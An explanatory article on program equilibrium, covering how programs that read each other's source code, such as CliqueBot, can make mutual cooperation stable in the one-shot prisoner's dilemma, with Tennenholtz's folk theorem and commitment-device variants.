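# Program equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma: choosing a program and choosing an action

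## The prisoner's dilemma, its actions, and programs that read programs

Program equilibrium is a concept in game theory for games in which each player submits a computer program that reads the text of the other player's program and then makes a move. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each pursue their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. When the ordinary game is played once, both players should defect, according to standard game theory. If the players choose programs instead of moves, mutual cooperation can be stable in the same technical sense that mutual defection is stable in the ordinary game, even though the payoffs are the same.

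### The base game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of this kind in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, and Albert Tucker added the prison sentences and the name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes two arrested bank robbers held in separate cells, to whom a prosecutor makes the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both are better off if neither confesses than if both do.

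Without the story, two players each choose one of two actions, cooperate (C) or defect (D), and neither knows the other's choice when choosing. These are the payoffs, with the row player's number first:

| | Other player: C | Other player: D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the base game, whose payoffs are at stake throughout. Only the order of the four payoffs makes it a prisoner's dilemma. From highest to lowest, they are the payoffs for defecting against a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating with a defector.

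The payoffs stand for everything a player cares about, and each player wants only their own payoff to be high. A player who refuses to defect out of concern for their partner has different payoffs and is therefore playing a different game. Suppose each player valued the sum of the two payoffs. Mutual cooperation would then be worth 6 to each of them, one-sided defection 5 and mutual defection 2, so cooperating would be better whatever the other did. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes this calculation for relatives who share genes and remarks that in their case there is no problem.

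### Dominance, best replies and equilibrium

An action is a single move in the base game. A strategy is a way of playing that a player can choose. In a game played once, a strategy is either an action or a lottery over actions, such as cooperating with probability one half. A best reply to the other player's choice is a choice that yields the highest payoff against it. D is the best reply to both actions, since against C it yields 5 while C yields 3, and against D it yields 1 while C yields 0.

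One choice strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, and lotteries do not change this. If the other player cooperates with probability q, defecting yields 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q points on average, while cooperating yields 3q. The difference is 1 + q, so defecting is better by at least one point for every value of q.

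A choice is weakly dominant if its payoff is never lower than the alternative's and is higher in at least one case. If the payoff for cooperating with a defector were 1 instead of 0, the two actions would have the same payoff against D, and defection would dominate only weakly.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices, each a best reply to the other. Put differently, neither player can gain by changing their own choice while the other's stays as it is. It takes a moment to check the four cells of the table:

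- Both cooperate: either player can move from 3 to 5 by defecting, so this is not an equilibrium.
- One cooperates and the other defects: the cooperator can move from 0 to 1 by defecting, so neither of these two cells is an equilibrium.
- Both defect: a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0, so nobody gains by switching and this is an equilibrium.

Randomizing between C and D adds no further equilibria, because a player who gives C any probability would do better by moving that probability to D. If D were only weakly dominant, there could be other equilibria. For example, if the payoff of 0 were raised to 1, it would also be an equilibrium for one player to cooperate and the other to defect, because the cooperator would gain nothing by switching and the defector would lose by switching.

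Howard lists three arguments for defecting, all of which hold for the payoffs above. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Defecting guarantees at least 1, while cooperating may bring 0. And defecting strictly dominates cooperating, which he considers the most powerful argument. The dominance argument is powerful partly because it assumes little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a player needs to know only their own payoffs to use it, not whether the other player is rational. But the argument compares a player's two actions while holding the other player's action fixed. That seems harmless with two prisoners in separate cells, since neither prisoner's action can change the other's.

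The best-known way to restore cooperation is to repeat the game. If the same two players meet repeatedly with no known last round, each can punish a defection later, and cooperation can be an equilibrium. Howard notes that if the number of rounds is fixed and known, both players defect throughout in every equilibrium. Players who meet only once have no later round in which to punish. According to van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, each prisoner would like to make their own commitment depend on the other's, and the difficulty is to say precisely what that could mean. Programs are one way to define such a commitment.

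### Handing in a program

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gives the example of two programmers who share a computer and must each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both gain if both open it, but each would most like to keep their own closed while the other's is open, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each programmer makes the choice by submitting a program written in an agreed language. The computer runs each program with the other's text as input. Each program outputs C or D, and the two outputs determine the payoffs as if the programmers had chosen those actions themselves.

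The players are the people or organizations that submit the programs and collect the payoffs; the programs themselves are not players. Each program reads the other, but the players cannot see the opposing program and then revise their own. They may talk beforehand and even agree on what to submit, but nothing binds them to the agreement. Each program receives the other's text, not its output, so any information it uses about the other's move must come from that text.

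In an interview for *49*, an episode of Filan's podcast on AI safety research, the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld observed that submitting programs would change very little by itself. A player could submit a program that defects, one that cooperates, or one that runs in a circle ten times and then cooperates, but the choice would still come down to C or D. Once each program can read the other's text, its output can depend on that text. The rules even allow programs that nobody has a reason to submit, such as Oesterheld's example of one that cooperates if the fifth character of the opposing text is an "a".

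The simplest programs ignore their input. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call the program that always cooperates CooperateBot and the one that always defects DefectBot, to distinguish the programs from the outputs Cooperate and Defect. If one player submits CooperateBot and the other DefectBot, the outputs are C and D and the payoffs are 0 and 5.

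### A program as instructions and as text

A program's text can be used in two ways. A computer can carry it out as a set of instructions, and the same program or another one can read it as a file and compare it with other files. Similarly, a cook can follow a recipe, and a proofreader can compare it letter by letter with another copy without cooking anything. Tennenholtz credits this point about programs to John von Neumann, who set it out in the 1940s in one of the founding documents of computer design.

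The standard example is a program that Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The computer runs CliqueBot's text as instructions, one of which is to compare that text with the opposing program's. CliqueBot uses the opposing program only as text to compare, and does not run it or work out what it would do. As Howard explains, the obvious way to use an opponent's program is to simulate it, but if the opposing program also simulates, neither ever finishes. CliqueBot avoids this problem because comparing two finite texts always ends.

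The comparison does not depend on what the texts mean. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld imagines one player writing "if the two programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writing "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate". The two rules express the same idea, but the programs defect against each other because their texts differ. A stray space in one of two otherwise identical programs has the same effect. A program that searches the opposing text for particular words, instead of comparing whole texts, can be exploited by a program that includes those words and defects. Oesterheld recalls a tournament of around 2014 in which many entries searched for words in this way, and the winner, as he remembers it, contained the right words and defected anyway.

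Van der Hoek and colleagues distinguish a program's text from the function it defines, which assigns an action to each set of texts the program might receive. Many texts can define the same function. In what follows, "program" means the text, so DefectBot with an extra space is a different program from DefectBot, though both defect against every opponent. Adding a space to CliqueBot also changes its behavior, because CliqueBot compares the opponent's text with its own, so the modified version cooperates with copies of itself instead of copies of the original.

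### How a program refers to its own text

To compare the other program's text with its own, a program needs access to its own text. It cannot simply contain a full quotation of itself, because the quotation would have to include another quotation, and so on without end. Van der Hoek and colleagues have the computer supply each program with its own text as an extra input. This input is unnecessary, however, because a program can reproduce its own text without reading it from anywhere. Programmers call a program that does this a quine, and the same technique gives any program access to its own text.

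An algorithm can recognize its own text without containing a complete copy of it, by storing half of the text and using it twice. Howard gives a version in plain English, which consists of some instructions followed by a copy of those instructions in quotation marks. If we call the instructions A, the whole algorithm reads A "A". Following A means, roughly, checking that the text under examination begins with the passage quoted after A, and that the rest of the text is that same passage in quotation marks. Since the quoted passage is A, the only text that passes is A "A", which is the algorithm itself.

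Howard also wrote this as a working 37-line BASIC program. The first eighteen lines carry out the comparison, the next eighteen repeat them as stored data, and the last line marks the end. The program goes through its stored lines twice. It first checks that the opposing program begins with those lines, then that it continues with the same lines marked as data. It prints "Same Program" or "Different Program". Replacing these messages with "cooperate" and "defect" gives CliqueBot, which Howard called MIRROR.

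The general result in logic is Kleene's recursion theorem. Roughly, whatever a program could compute if it were given its own text, some program can compute without being given it. Barasz and colleagues use "quining" loosely for both this theorem and the diagonal lemma, its counterpart for formulas. A program with access to its own text has a string of characters to work with. It can use the string without running itself, and access to the string does not by itself let it know its output in advance.

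### Two questions

When players submit programs, we can ask what a program should output or which program a player should submit. The first question is about an action, C or D, against a particular opposing program, while the second is about a text that produces an action against any opposing program it may meet. A player who submits CliqueBot has chosen neither C nor D. If the other player also submits CliqueBot, both programs output C, and that pair is an equilibrium. If the other player submits DefectBot, both programs output D.

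The word "strategy" makes it easy to confuse choosing an action with choosing a program. Tennenholtz uses it for a move in the base game, which in his account is a program's output, and he also observes that a program is itself a strategy in the game where players choose programs. Both uses are correct, so "the best strategy is to defect" has two meanings, and an argument for one may not support the other.

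An imaginary tournament of Howard's gives some reason to expect different answers. Five copies of DefectBot and five of CliqueBot enter, and each entry plays every other once. Each DefectBot gets 1 from mutual defection in each of its nine matches, for a total of 9. Each CliqueBot gets 3 from each of its four copies and 1 from each of the five DefectBots, for a total of 17. (Howard's own payoffs give 2 for mutual cooperation, so his total for CliqueBot is 13.) DefectBot outputs the dominant action in every match but still scores less than CliqueBot. The result depends on which other programs enter, since a lone CliqueBot among nine DefectBots would score 9, the same as each of them.

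### The idea up to 2004

Robert Axelrod ran tournaments of programs around 1980, but his programs played the repeated game and responded to past moves, not to each other's texts. Kenneth Binmore suggested studying players who have their Gödel numbers, numerical codes for their programs, written on their foreheads, although he regarded cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational. R. Preston McAfee worked out the self-recognising program and applied it to the dilemma in an unpublished paper of 1984. Howard reached the same result independently in 1988 and learned of McAfee's paper only as his own was about to go to print. Van der Hoek and colleagues credit Howard with introducing the concept, but McAfee's paper came first, as Howard acknowledged. Ariel Rubinstein took up the setting in his 1998 book on bounded rationality. Tennenholtz named the concept program equilibrium in 2004 and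 defined it as a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) lists McAfee, Howard, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz as the sources of the idea.

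## How the program game and its equilibria are defined

A program equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a game in which the players choose programs. A game consists of players, a set of choices for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. We already have the two players and the payoffs of the base game. To define the program game, we still need a list of the programs the players may submit and a rule that turns each pair of programs into a pair of payoffs.

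### From two texts to two payoffs

The construction takes four steps, which Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, set out in full:

1. Fix a set of programs from which both players choose. It contains at least the constant programs, which output the same action whatever they read. In the prisoner's dilemma these are CooperateBot and DefectBot.
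2. Write run(p, q) for the action that program p outputs when its input is the text of program q.
3. Run each program on the other's text. If player 1 submits p₁ and player 2 submits p₂, player 1's action is run(p₁, p₂) and player 2's action is run(p₂, p₁).
4. Look up the payoffs of those two actions in the base game. If u₁(a, b) is player 1's payoff when player 1's action is a and player 2's is b, then player 1's payoff in the program game is

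U₁(p₁, p₂) = u₁(run(p₁, p₂), run(p₂, p₁)).

Player 2's payoff, U₂, is defined from u₂ in the same way. The lower-case u applies to a pair of actions and the capital U to a pair of programs. For example, suppose player 1 submits CliqueBot and player 2 submits CooperateBot. CliqueBot outputs D because the two programs' texts differ, and CooperateBot always outputs C, so player 1's payoff is 5 and player 2's is 0.

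The action run(p, q) depends only on the two texts. Nobody can submit a program that has CliqueBot's text but behaves differently from CliqueBot.

The set in step 1 must be defined exactly, because whether a pair of programs is an equilibrium depends on every program a player could have submitted instead. Tennenholtz defines the set with a formal grammar, like those used to define programming languages. A text counts as a program if the grammar's rules can generate it. Programs in his very small language can store a value, compare two items (including whole program texts), branch on the result with an if-then-else instruction, and output an action. He adds that the details matter little as long as the language has these operations, which any ordinary programming language does.

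### Programs that never finish

Step 3 fails if a program runs forever. For example, a program that simulates its opponent and copies the output halts against DefectBot but not against a copy of itself. Because halting can depend on the opponent, Duclaux and colleagues apply the condition to a whole set of programs. They call a set mutually halting if every program in it outputs an action against every program in it, including itself. No such set can contain the simulator, even though it halts against both constant programs.

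Tennenholtz avoids the problem by leaving loops out of his language. A program without loops carries out each instruction at most once, and he requires every branch to end with an output, so each program halts whatever its input. This restriction also means that programs can compare each other's texts but cannot run each other. A player who submits a text that breaks the rules of the grammar gets a payoff lower than any in the base game, and everyone else gets one higher than any in the base game, so nobody can gain by submitting a faulty program. With the payoffs used here, the offender could get −1 and the other player 6.

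Cooper and colleagues take a more permissive approach. They let players submit programs that may not halt, and leave the payoffs undefined when that happens. A program then counts as a best reply if it does at least as well as every alternative that halts against the opposing program. But a player might escape the other program's response by preventing that program from halting. Cooper and colleagues therefore add restrictions that rule this out when they consider simulation-based programs in general.

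The rules could also assign a default action, for instance by counting any program that has output nothing after a billion steps as having output D. Every pair of programs then has payoffs. Without a step limit, the computer would have to recognize programs that will never halt, and no general procedure can do that.

Formalisms also differ in whether they supply each program with its own text. Tennenholtz's language has a keyword that stands for the text of the program containing it, and Cooper and colleagues assume that programs can access their own source code. Full programming languages do not need such a feature, because a program can reproduce its own text without it. Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma does not need the keyword either. It compares the two players' submitted texts and cooperates if they match, so it does not have to know which text is its own.

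### The equilibrium condition

A program equilibrium is a pair of programs (p₁, p₂) such that, for every program p′ in the set,

U₁(p₁, p₂) ≥ U₁(p′, p₂) and U₂(p₁, p₂) ≥ U₂(p₁, p′).

In words, each program is a best reply to the other, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs and U gives the payoffs.

Player 1's program appears twice in the formula for U₁, because it produces player 1's action and is also the text that player 2's program reads. The alternative p′ replaces p₁ in both places, so player 1's payoff after the switch is u₁(run(p′, p₂), run(p₂, p′)). Both players' actions may therefore change, even though the definition holds player 2's program fixed.

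In the base game, a player who switches from C to D does not change the other player's action. In the program game, the definition of equilibrium holds the other player's program fixed, but that program's output can change. Suppose both players have submitted CliqueBot. If player 1 switches to a program that defects, player 2's program outputs D because player 1's text is different. It is easy to assume mistakenly that player 2 would still cooperate, and so to expect the switch to raise player 1's payoff from 3 to 5.

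The inequality above defines a pure program equilibrium, in which each player submits one program for certain. A player could also use a lottery, drawing a program at random. A mixed program equilibrium is a pair of lotteries in which neither player can raise their average payoff by changing only their own. "Program equilibrium" means the pure kind unless a lottery over programs is mentioned.

### A program game with three programs

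The smallest interesting example has a set of three programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot and CliqueBot. All three halt against one another. Here are the payoffs, with the row player's number first:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **DefectBot** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

The four cells at the top left reproduce the base game, because constant programs behave like the actions they output. CliqueBot's row is the same as DefectBot's except in the last column, because CliqueBot defects against every program in this set except a copy of itself.

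No cell that involves CooperateBot is an equilibrium. Whoever submits CooperateBot would do better with DefectBot, moving from 3 to 5 against CooperateBot and from 0 to 1 against either of the other programs. If one player submits DefectBot and the other CliqueBot, both receive 1, but the player with DefectBot could switch to CliqueBot and receive 3. That leaves two cells:

- Both submit DefectBot: a switch to CooperateBot lowers a player's payoff from 1 to 0, and a switch to CliqueBot leaves it at 1. Nobody gains, so this is an equilibrium.
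- Both submit CliqueBot: a switch to CooperateBot lowers a player's payoff from 3 to 0, and a switch to DefectBot lowers it from 3 to 1. This is also an equilibrium.

Mutual defection is a strict equilibrium of the base game, since a player who switches from D to C loses a point. The pair of DefectBots is an equilibrium of the program game but not a strict one, since a player can switch to CliqueBot without losing anything. If both players switch, each gains 2 points.

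Lotteries over the three programs add no further equilibria. Neither player would give CooperateBot any probability, because DefectBot strictly dominates it in this table. If the other player submits CliqueBot with probability q and DefectBot otherwise, CliqueBot yields 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q on average and DefectBot yields 1. CliqueBot is therefore the better choice whenever q is above zero, and if one player submits it for certain, the other will too.

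In this table CliqueBot also weakly dominates DefectBot, but that depends on which programs are in the set. If we add a program that cooperates with DefectBot's exact text and defects against everything else, DefectBot gets 5 against it and CliqueBot gets 1.

### Why no program does better against CliqueBot

The three-by-three table covers only three programs, but a short proof shows that no other program can exploit CliqueBot either. Suppose player 2 submits CliqueBot and player 1 submits any program p.

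- If p's text is identical to CliqueBot's, both programs output C and player 1 receives 3.
- If p's text differs by even one character, CliqueBot outputs D. Player 1 then receives 1 if p outputs D and 0 if p outputs C.

Player 1 therefore gets 3 by submitting CliqueBot and at most 1 by submitting any other program, so CliqueBot is the only best reply to itself. The same argument applies to player 2, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz proves this for any prisoner's dilemma, since a player who deviates gets at most the payoff for mutual defection, which is always less than the payoff for mutual cooperation.

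The proof doesn't depend on how p works. Player 1 might submit a program that analyzes CliqueBot's code in depth or predicts its output perfectly, but the program's text would still differ from CliqueBot's, so CliqueBot would defect. The proof also holds however non-halting programs are treated. If p runs forever, player 1 gets either 1 or 0 under a default action, and even less under a penalty. The proof is so simple because CliqueBot checks only the other program's text, which is also why Cooper and colleagues call such equilibria extremely fragile.

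### What happens to the equilibria of the base game

In the three-by-three table, mutual defection is still an equilibrium outcome, because the pair of DefectBots is an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if a pair of actions is an equilibrium of any base game, the two constant programs that output those actions are a program equilibrium.

Let a₁ and a₂ be the players' actions in a Nash equilibrium of the base game, and suppose player 2 submits the constant program for a₂, which outputs a₂ whatever its input. If player 1's program outputs an action b, player 1 receives u₁(b, a₂). This cannot exceed u₁(a₁, a₂), because a₁ is a best reply to a₂ in the base game. The constant program for a₁ is therefore a best reply to the constant program for a₂, and the same holds with the players reversed.

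The converse also holds for constant programs. If two of them form a program equilibrium, their actions form an equilibrium of the base game, since otherwise one player could submit the constant program for a better action. A pair of CooperateBots is therefore not an equilibrium, although a pair of CliqueBots is, and all four programs output C. Whether a pair of programs is an equilibrium depends on what the programs would output against other program texts, and we cannot determine this from the actions they output against each other.

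Some base games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no equilibrium in which both players choose an action for certain. Nash proved that every game with finitely many choices has an equilibrium if players may use lotteries. Duclaux and colleagues use this result to show that the program game still has at least a mixed program equilibrium whenever the set of programs is finite and mutually halting.

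### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

CliqueBot makes one new outcome stable. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem that describes which payoffs program equilibria can achieve in general. The name comes from repeated games, where game theorists knew a similar result long before anyone published it.

The theorem depends on how severely the players can punish each other. A player's minimax value is the lowest average payoff the other player can hold them to by committing to a lottery over actions, assuming they give the best reply to that lottery. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to a player who cooperates with probability q is D, which yields 1 + 4q. The harshest punishment is therefore to defect with certainty (q = 0), so each player's minimax value is 1.

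For two players, the theorem is as follows. A pair of average payoffs is the result of some program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

- The payoffs are feasible, meaning that the players would receive them on average if each drew an action from some lottery, independently of the other.
- The payoffs are individually rational, meaning that neither player receives less than their minimax value.

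To prove that such payoffs are achievable, Tennenholtz generalizes CliqueBot. Take any two lotteries, one for each player, whose average payoffs meet both conditions. Both players submit the same program, which contains these lotteries and a punishment for each player, and follows two rules:

- If the two texts are identical, output player 1's lottery when player 1 submitted this program and player 2's lottery when player 2 submitted it.
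- If the texts differ, output the lottery that holds the other player to their minimax value.

To apply the first rule, the program needs the number of the player who submitted it. Tennenholtz's language supplies this number, so two identical texts can output different lotteries. If neither player deviates, the texts match and the players receive the intended payoffs. If one player submits a different text, the other player's program outputs the punishment lottery, which holds the deviator to at most their minimax value. The intended payoff is at least that high for each player, so neither gains by deviating and the pair is a program equilibrium.

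Conversely, every program equilibrium of a two-player game gives each player at least their minimax value. Tennenholtz leaves this to the reader, but the proof is short. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player has a lottery over actions that yields at least this value on average, whatever the other player does. A player who was getting less could therefore do better by submitting a constant program that outputs this lottery. In the prisoner's dilemma, that program is DefectBot, which gets at least 1 against any program, so no program equilibrium can leave a player with less than 1.

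The construction also works for more than two players. Each program compares its text with the other players' programs in a fixed order and punishes the first player whose text does not match. If one player deviates, everyone else therefore punishes that player. The program does not need a separate rule for when several players deviate at once, because equilibrium only requires that no player gain by deviating alone.

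The theorem closely resembles the one for repeated games, but the program game needs no later rounds for punishment. A deviation is visible in a program's text before anyone acts, so other programs respond to it in the same round. In equilibrium, programs never have to punish.

### An unequal equilibrium

The folk theorem covers outcomes other than mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Suppose both players submit a program of the kind just described. If the texts match, player 1's program outputs C, and player 2's outputs C or D with probability one half each. If the texts differ, the program outputs D.

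Half the time both programs cooperate, and half the time player 2's program defects while player 1's cooperates. Player 1 receives 3 × ½ + 0 × ½ = 1.5 on average, half as much as under mutual cooperation, and player 2 receives 3 × ½ + 5 × ½ = 4. The pair is still an equilibrium. If player 1 submits any other text, player 2's program outputs D and player 1 receives at most 1, which is less than 1.5. If player 2 tries to get 5 every time by submitting DefectBot, player 1's program outputs D and player 2 receives 1 instead of 4.

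It does not count as a deviation when player 2's program draws D, because player 1's program checks the text of that program and has no access to the result of the draw. The text contains the lottery and is the same as the one agreed on.

If player 2's program defects with probability x in such an arrangement, player 1 receives 3(1 − x) and player 2 receives 3 + 2x. The payoffs are most unequal when x is two thirds, where player 1 receives 1 and player 2 receives about 4.33. If x were any higher, player 1 would do better to submit DefectBot. Every x from zero to two thirds gives a program equilibrium, and the theorem does not determine which one the players will settle on.

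### What the theorem assumes about chance

Tennenholtz's programs output lotteries over actions. If a program outputs (½, ½), its player cooperates with probability one half, and the draw takes place after both programs have finished. A computer can represent only some probabilities exactly, such as one half but not two thirds. With k binary digits, it can come within 2⁻ᵏ of any probability. Cooper and colleagues model the same kind of chance with deterministic programs, each of which receives its own sequence of random numbers as an additional input.

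In both versions the draws are independent, so the two programs cannot coordinate on the result of a single coin toss. This restriction matters a great deal in other games, but in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, independent lotteries can produce every pair of average payoffs that a shared coin could.

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give an example in which each player can fight or relinquish. If both fight, each receives 2. If only one fights, that player receives 10 and the other 0. If both relinquish, each receives 0. The players could use a shared coin to decide which of them fights, and each would then receive 5 on average. Without a shared coin, if each independently fights with probability p, each receives 2p² + 10p(1 − p) = 10p − 8p² on average. This is highest when p is 5/8, where it equals 3⅛. Kalai and colleagues give 3⅛ as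 the best equal payoff from program equilibria in a variant of this game with two styles of fighting.

One remedy is Cooper and colleagues' correlated program game, in which all the programs receive a common random sequence in addition to their private ones. Kalai and colleagues reach the same payoffs without any outside source of randomness, using a more abstract version of the program game.

### Commitment devices

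Kalai and colleagues replace programs with commitment devices. A device is anything to which a player can delegate the choice of action, such as a lawyer, a contract or a published price. The formalism describes only how devices respond to each other. Each player has a set of devices, and a response function assigns a pair of actions to each pair of devices. This function replaces step 3 of the program game, but it does not involve running code, so the question of halting does not arise. Any response function is allowed if it gives a definite answer for every pair, so a program game with a mutually halting set and deterministic programs is a special case.

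Their main illustration is a divorce in which each spouse can be cooperative or aggressive, with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each may hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who is cooperative if the other lawyer is also flexible and aggressive otherwise. The tough lawyer corresponds to DefectBot and the flexible lawyer to CliqueBot. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, they cooperate, and this is an equilibrium. The lawyers recognize each other's type instead of comparing texts, so differences in spelling don't matter. But the formalism assumes that they can do this, whereas CliqueBot contains the instructions for the comparison.

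The spouses may also do without a lawyer, and Kalai and colleagues attach some importance to this option. They call a set of devices voluntary if each player can choose any action directly and the other player's device cannot respond to which action it is. A flexible lawyer is aggressive toward any spouse who comes without a lawyer, whether or not that spouse intends to cooperate. CooperateBot and DefectBot do not make the set of all programs voluntary, because some programs read their text and treat the two differently.

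Kalai and colleagues get the effect of a shared coin by using a device with three parts: a target, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. In the fighting game, the target might be "player 1 fights alone half the time, and player 2 fights alone the other half". If both devices have the same target, the response function adds the two numbers and keeps only the fractional part of the sum. Player 1 fights if the result is at most one half, and player 2 fights otherwise. For example, if the players submit 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3, the result is 0.3, and player 1 fights.

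Each player picks their number at random, with every value equally likely. The result is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the other player submits, so neither player can influence the odds. If a player names a different target, both devices use their fallback action, which here is to fight. This limits the deviator to 2, less than the 5 they would have received.

With this construction, Kalai and colleagues prove that equilibria of a commitment game can achieve every individually rational payoff pair that a shared coin could produce, in any finite two-player game. Their result is stronger than Tennenholtz's because their players randomize at a different point. Tennenholtz's players each submit a single program that outputs a lottery over actions, whereas players in the commitment game choose by lottery among deterministic devices. Kalai and colleagues see advantages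 in both approaches. Players can choose a device by lottery in their heads, without building one that randomizes. But a device with a definite fallback action might reveal it to the other device, which could then prepare the best reply to that punishment. Their set of devices excludes any that respond this way.

### Conditions on the text and conditions on the action

In both formalisms, a player's submission responds to the other player's submission, not to the resulting action. Kalai and colleagues explain why with an example of two shops that each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. If "price" means the other shop's final selling price, no pair of prices satisfies both promises, because each would have to be $50 below the other. If it means the other shop's advertised price, both shops sell at $450.

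Van der Hoek and colleagues wanted programs that could implement "I will cooperate if he will" however the other program was written. Comparing the functions that two programs define, instead of their texts, would achieve this, but no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs define the same function. They therefore use a simpler kind of program, a decision tree in which each branch has a condition on the players' actions, possibly including the action the program is about to output.

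Such conditions can be circular, so van der Hoek and colleagues look for coherent outcomes. An outcome is coherent if every action in it satisfies the condition on which the program was supposed to choose it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the number of coherent outcomes varies with the pair of programs:

- If both programs cooperate exactly when the other cooperates, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both coherent.
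- If one cooperates exactly when the other cooperates, and the other cooperates exactly when the first defects, no outcome is coherent.
- If one program always cooperates and the other cooperates exactly when its opponent does, mutual cooperation is the only coherent outcome.

Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that there is exactly one coherent outcome whenever no decision depends on itself through a chain of other decisions. In general, determining whether a coherent outcome exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

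Coherence is a condition on which actions can result from a given pair of programs, and it does not depend on payoffs. It therefore replaces run in the program game, not equilibrium. Because it can allow several outcomes or none, it does not by itself assign payoffs to every pair of programs. We need a further rule that picks one outcome for each pair before we can ask whether a player would gain by submitting a different program.

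## What the player chooses and what the program outputs

In the base game, defection pays more whatever the other player does. This does not carry over to choosing a program, even though the payoffs are the same and each program still outputs C or D. A player who faces CliqueBot gets 3 by submitting CliqueBot and at most 1 by submitting any program that defects. Writing out the argument for defection in steps shows where it fails for programs.

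### The argument for defection, step by step

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whatever the other side does, D pays more than C.
2. What the other side does does not depend on the player's own choice.
3. So the player should choose D.

*The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, supports premise 1 with the dominance argument, which compares D with C in each of the two cases.

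Short statements of the argument often omit premise 2 and go straight from these two cases to D, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Suppose a student is choosing between the cinema and revision on the evening before an exam. Passing after the cinema is worth 5 to them, passing after revision 3, failing after the cinema 1 and failing after revision 0. Premise 1 is true, since the cinema is better whether they pass or fail. But if the student will pass only by revising, the choice is between revising and passing, worth 3, and going to the cinema and failing, worth 1, so they should revise.

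In the base game, premise 2 is also true, because a player's switch from C to D does not change the other player's action. Some writers dispute this when the players are near-copies who reason in the same way. But it is hard to deny for two strangers in separate cells, so the argument for D is sound in that case.

### Why the argument fails for programs

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes each program as a function that maps the opponent's program to C or D, possibly with probabilities. Player 2's action is therefore run(p₂, p₁), which takes player 1's chosen program, p₁, as input. As Duclaux and colleagues put it, a player's choice can affect what the opponent does. If "what the other side does" means the action the other program outputs, premise 2 is false.

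If "what the other side does" means the program that the other player submits, premise 2 is true but premise 1 is false. The other player's program does not depend on the player's own choice, because neither player sees the other's program before submitting. Premise 1 then means that, whatever program the other player submits, a program that outputs D earns more than one that outputs C. This is false when the other player submits CliqueBot, because a second CliqueBot outputs C and earns 3, while DefectBot outputs D and earns 1.

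| What "the other side does" means | Premise 1 | Premise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The other player's action in the base game | True | True |
| The action the other program outputs | True | False |
| The program the other player submits | False | True |

The argument appears to work for programs only if the phrase changes meaning between the premises. The principle of dominance itself is sound. If one program earned more than another against every program the other player might submit, a player would have no reason to submit the worse one.

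Premise 2 holds against some opposing programs. CooperateBot and DefectBot each output a fixed action whatever they read, and D is the better output against either of them, for the reason given in the argument.

D can still be the best output when premise 2 fails. Oesterheld's program that cooperates if the fifth character of the opposing text is an "a" is an example. Its output depends on the opposing text, but a player can put an "a" in the fifth place, output D and receive 5. Against a program without randomness, the best reply outputs C only if some text that outputs C gets that program to cooperate and no text that outputs D does. CliqueBot meets both conditions because it cooperates with only one text, and that text outputs C in return.

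### The switched output

Suppose both players have submitted CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so each is about to receive 3. Player 1 cannot get 5 by switching to D while player 2's program still cooperates. To output D here, player 1 would have to submit a different program, and player 2's CliqueBot would then defect.

To play D, player 1 has to submit a text that outputs D. The smallest edit is to change "cooperate" to "defect" in the instruction for identical texts, which produces a program that defects against everything. Player 2's CliqueBot compares this text with its own, finds one word different and outputs D, so player 1 receives 1.

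In the formula for U₁, the new text has to replace the old one in both places. If p₁ and p₂ are the two CliqueBots and p′ is the edited text, player 1's payoff is u₁(run(p′, p₂), run(p₂, p′)) = u₁(D, D) = 1. Leaving the old text in the second place repeats the mistake and gives u₁(run(p′, p₂), run(p₂, p₁)) = u₁(D, C) = 5.

In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld uses a version of the dilemma that makes the two effects easier to tell apart. Each player either raises their own payoff by 1 or raises the other's by 3. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects alone gets 4. Defecting always adds 1 to a player's own payoff, which is all that premise 1 means here. Against CliqueBot, a player who switches to a program that defects gains that 1 but loses the 3 that the other program would have provided.

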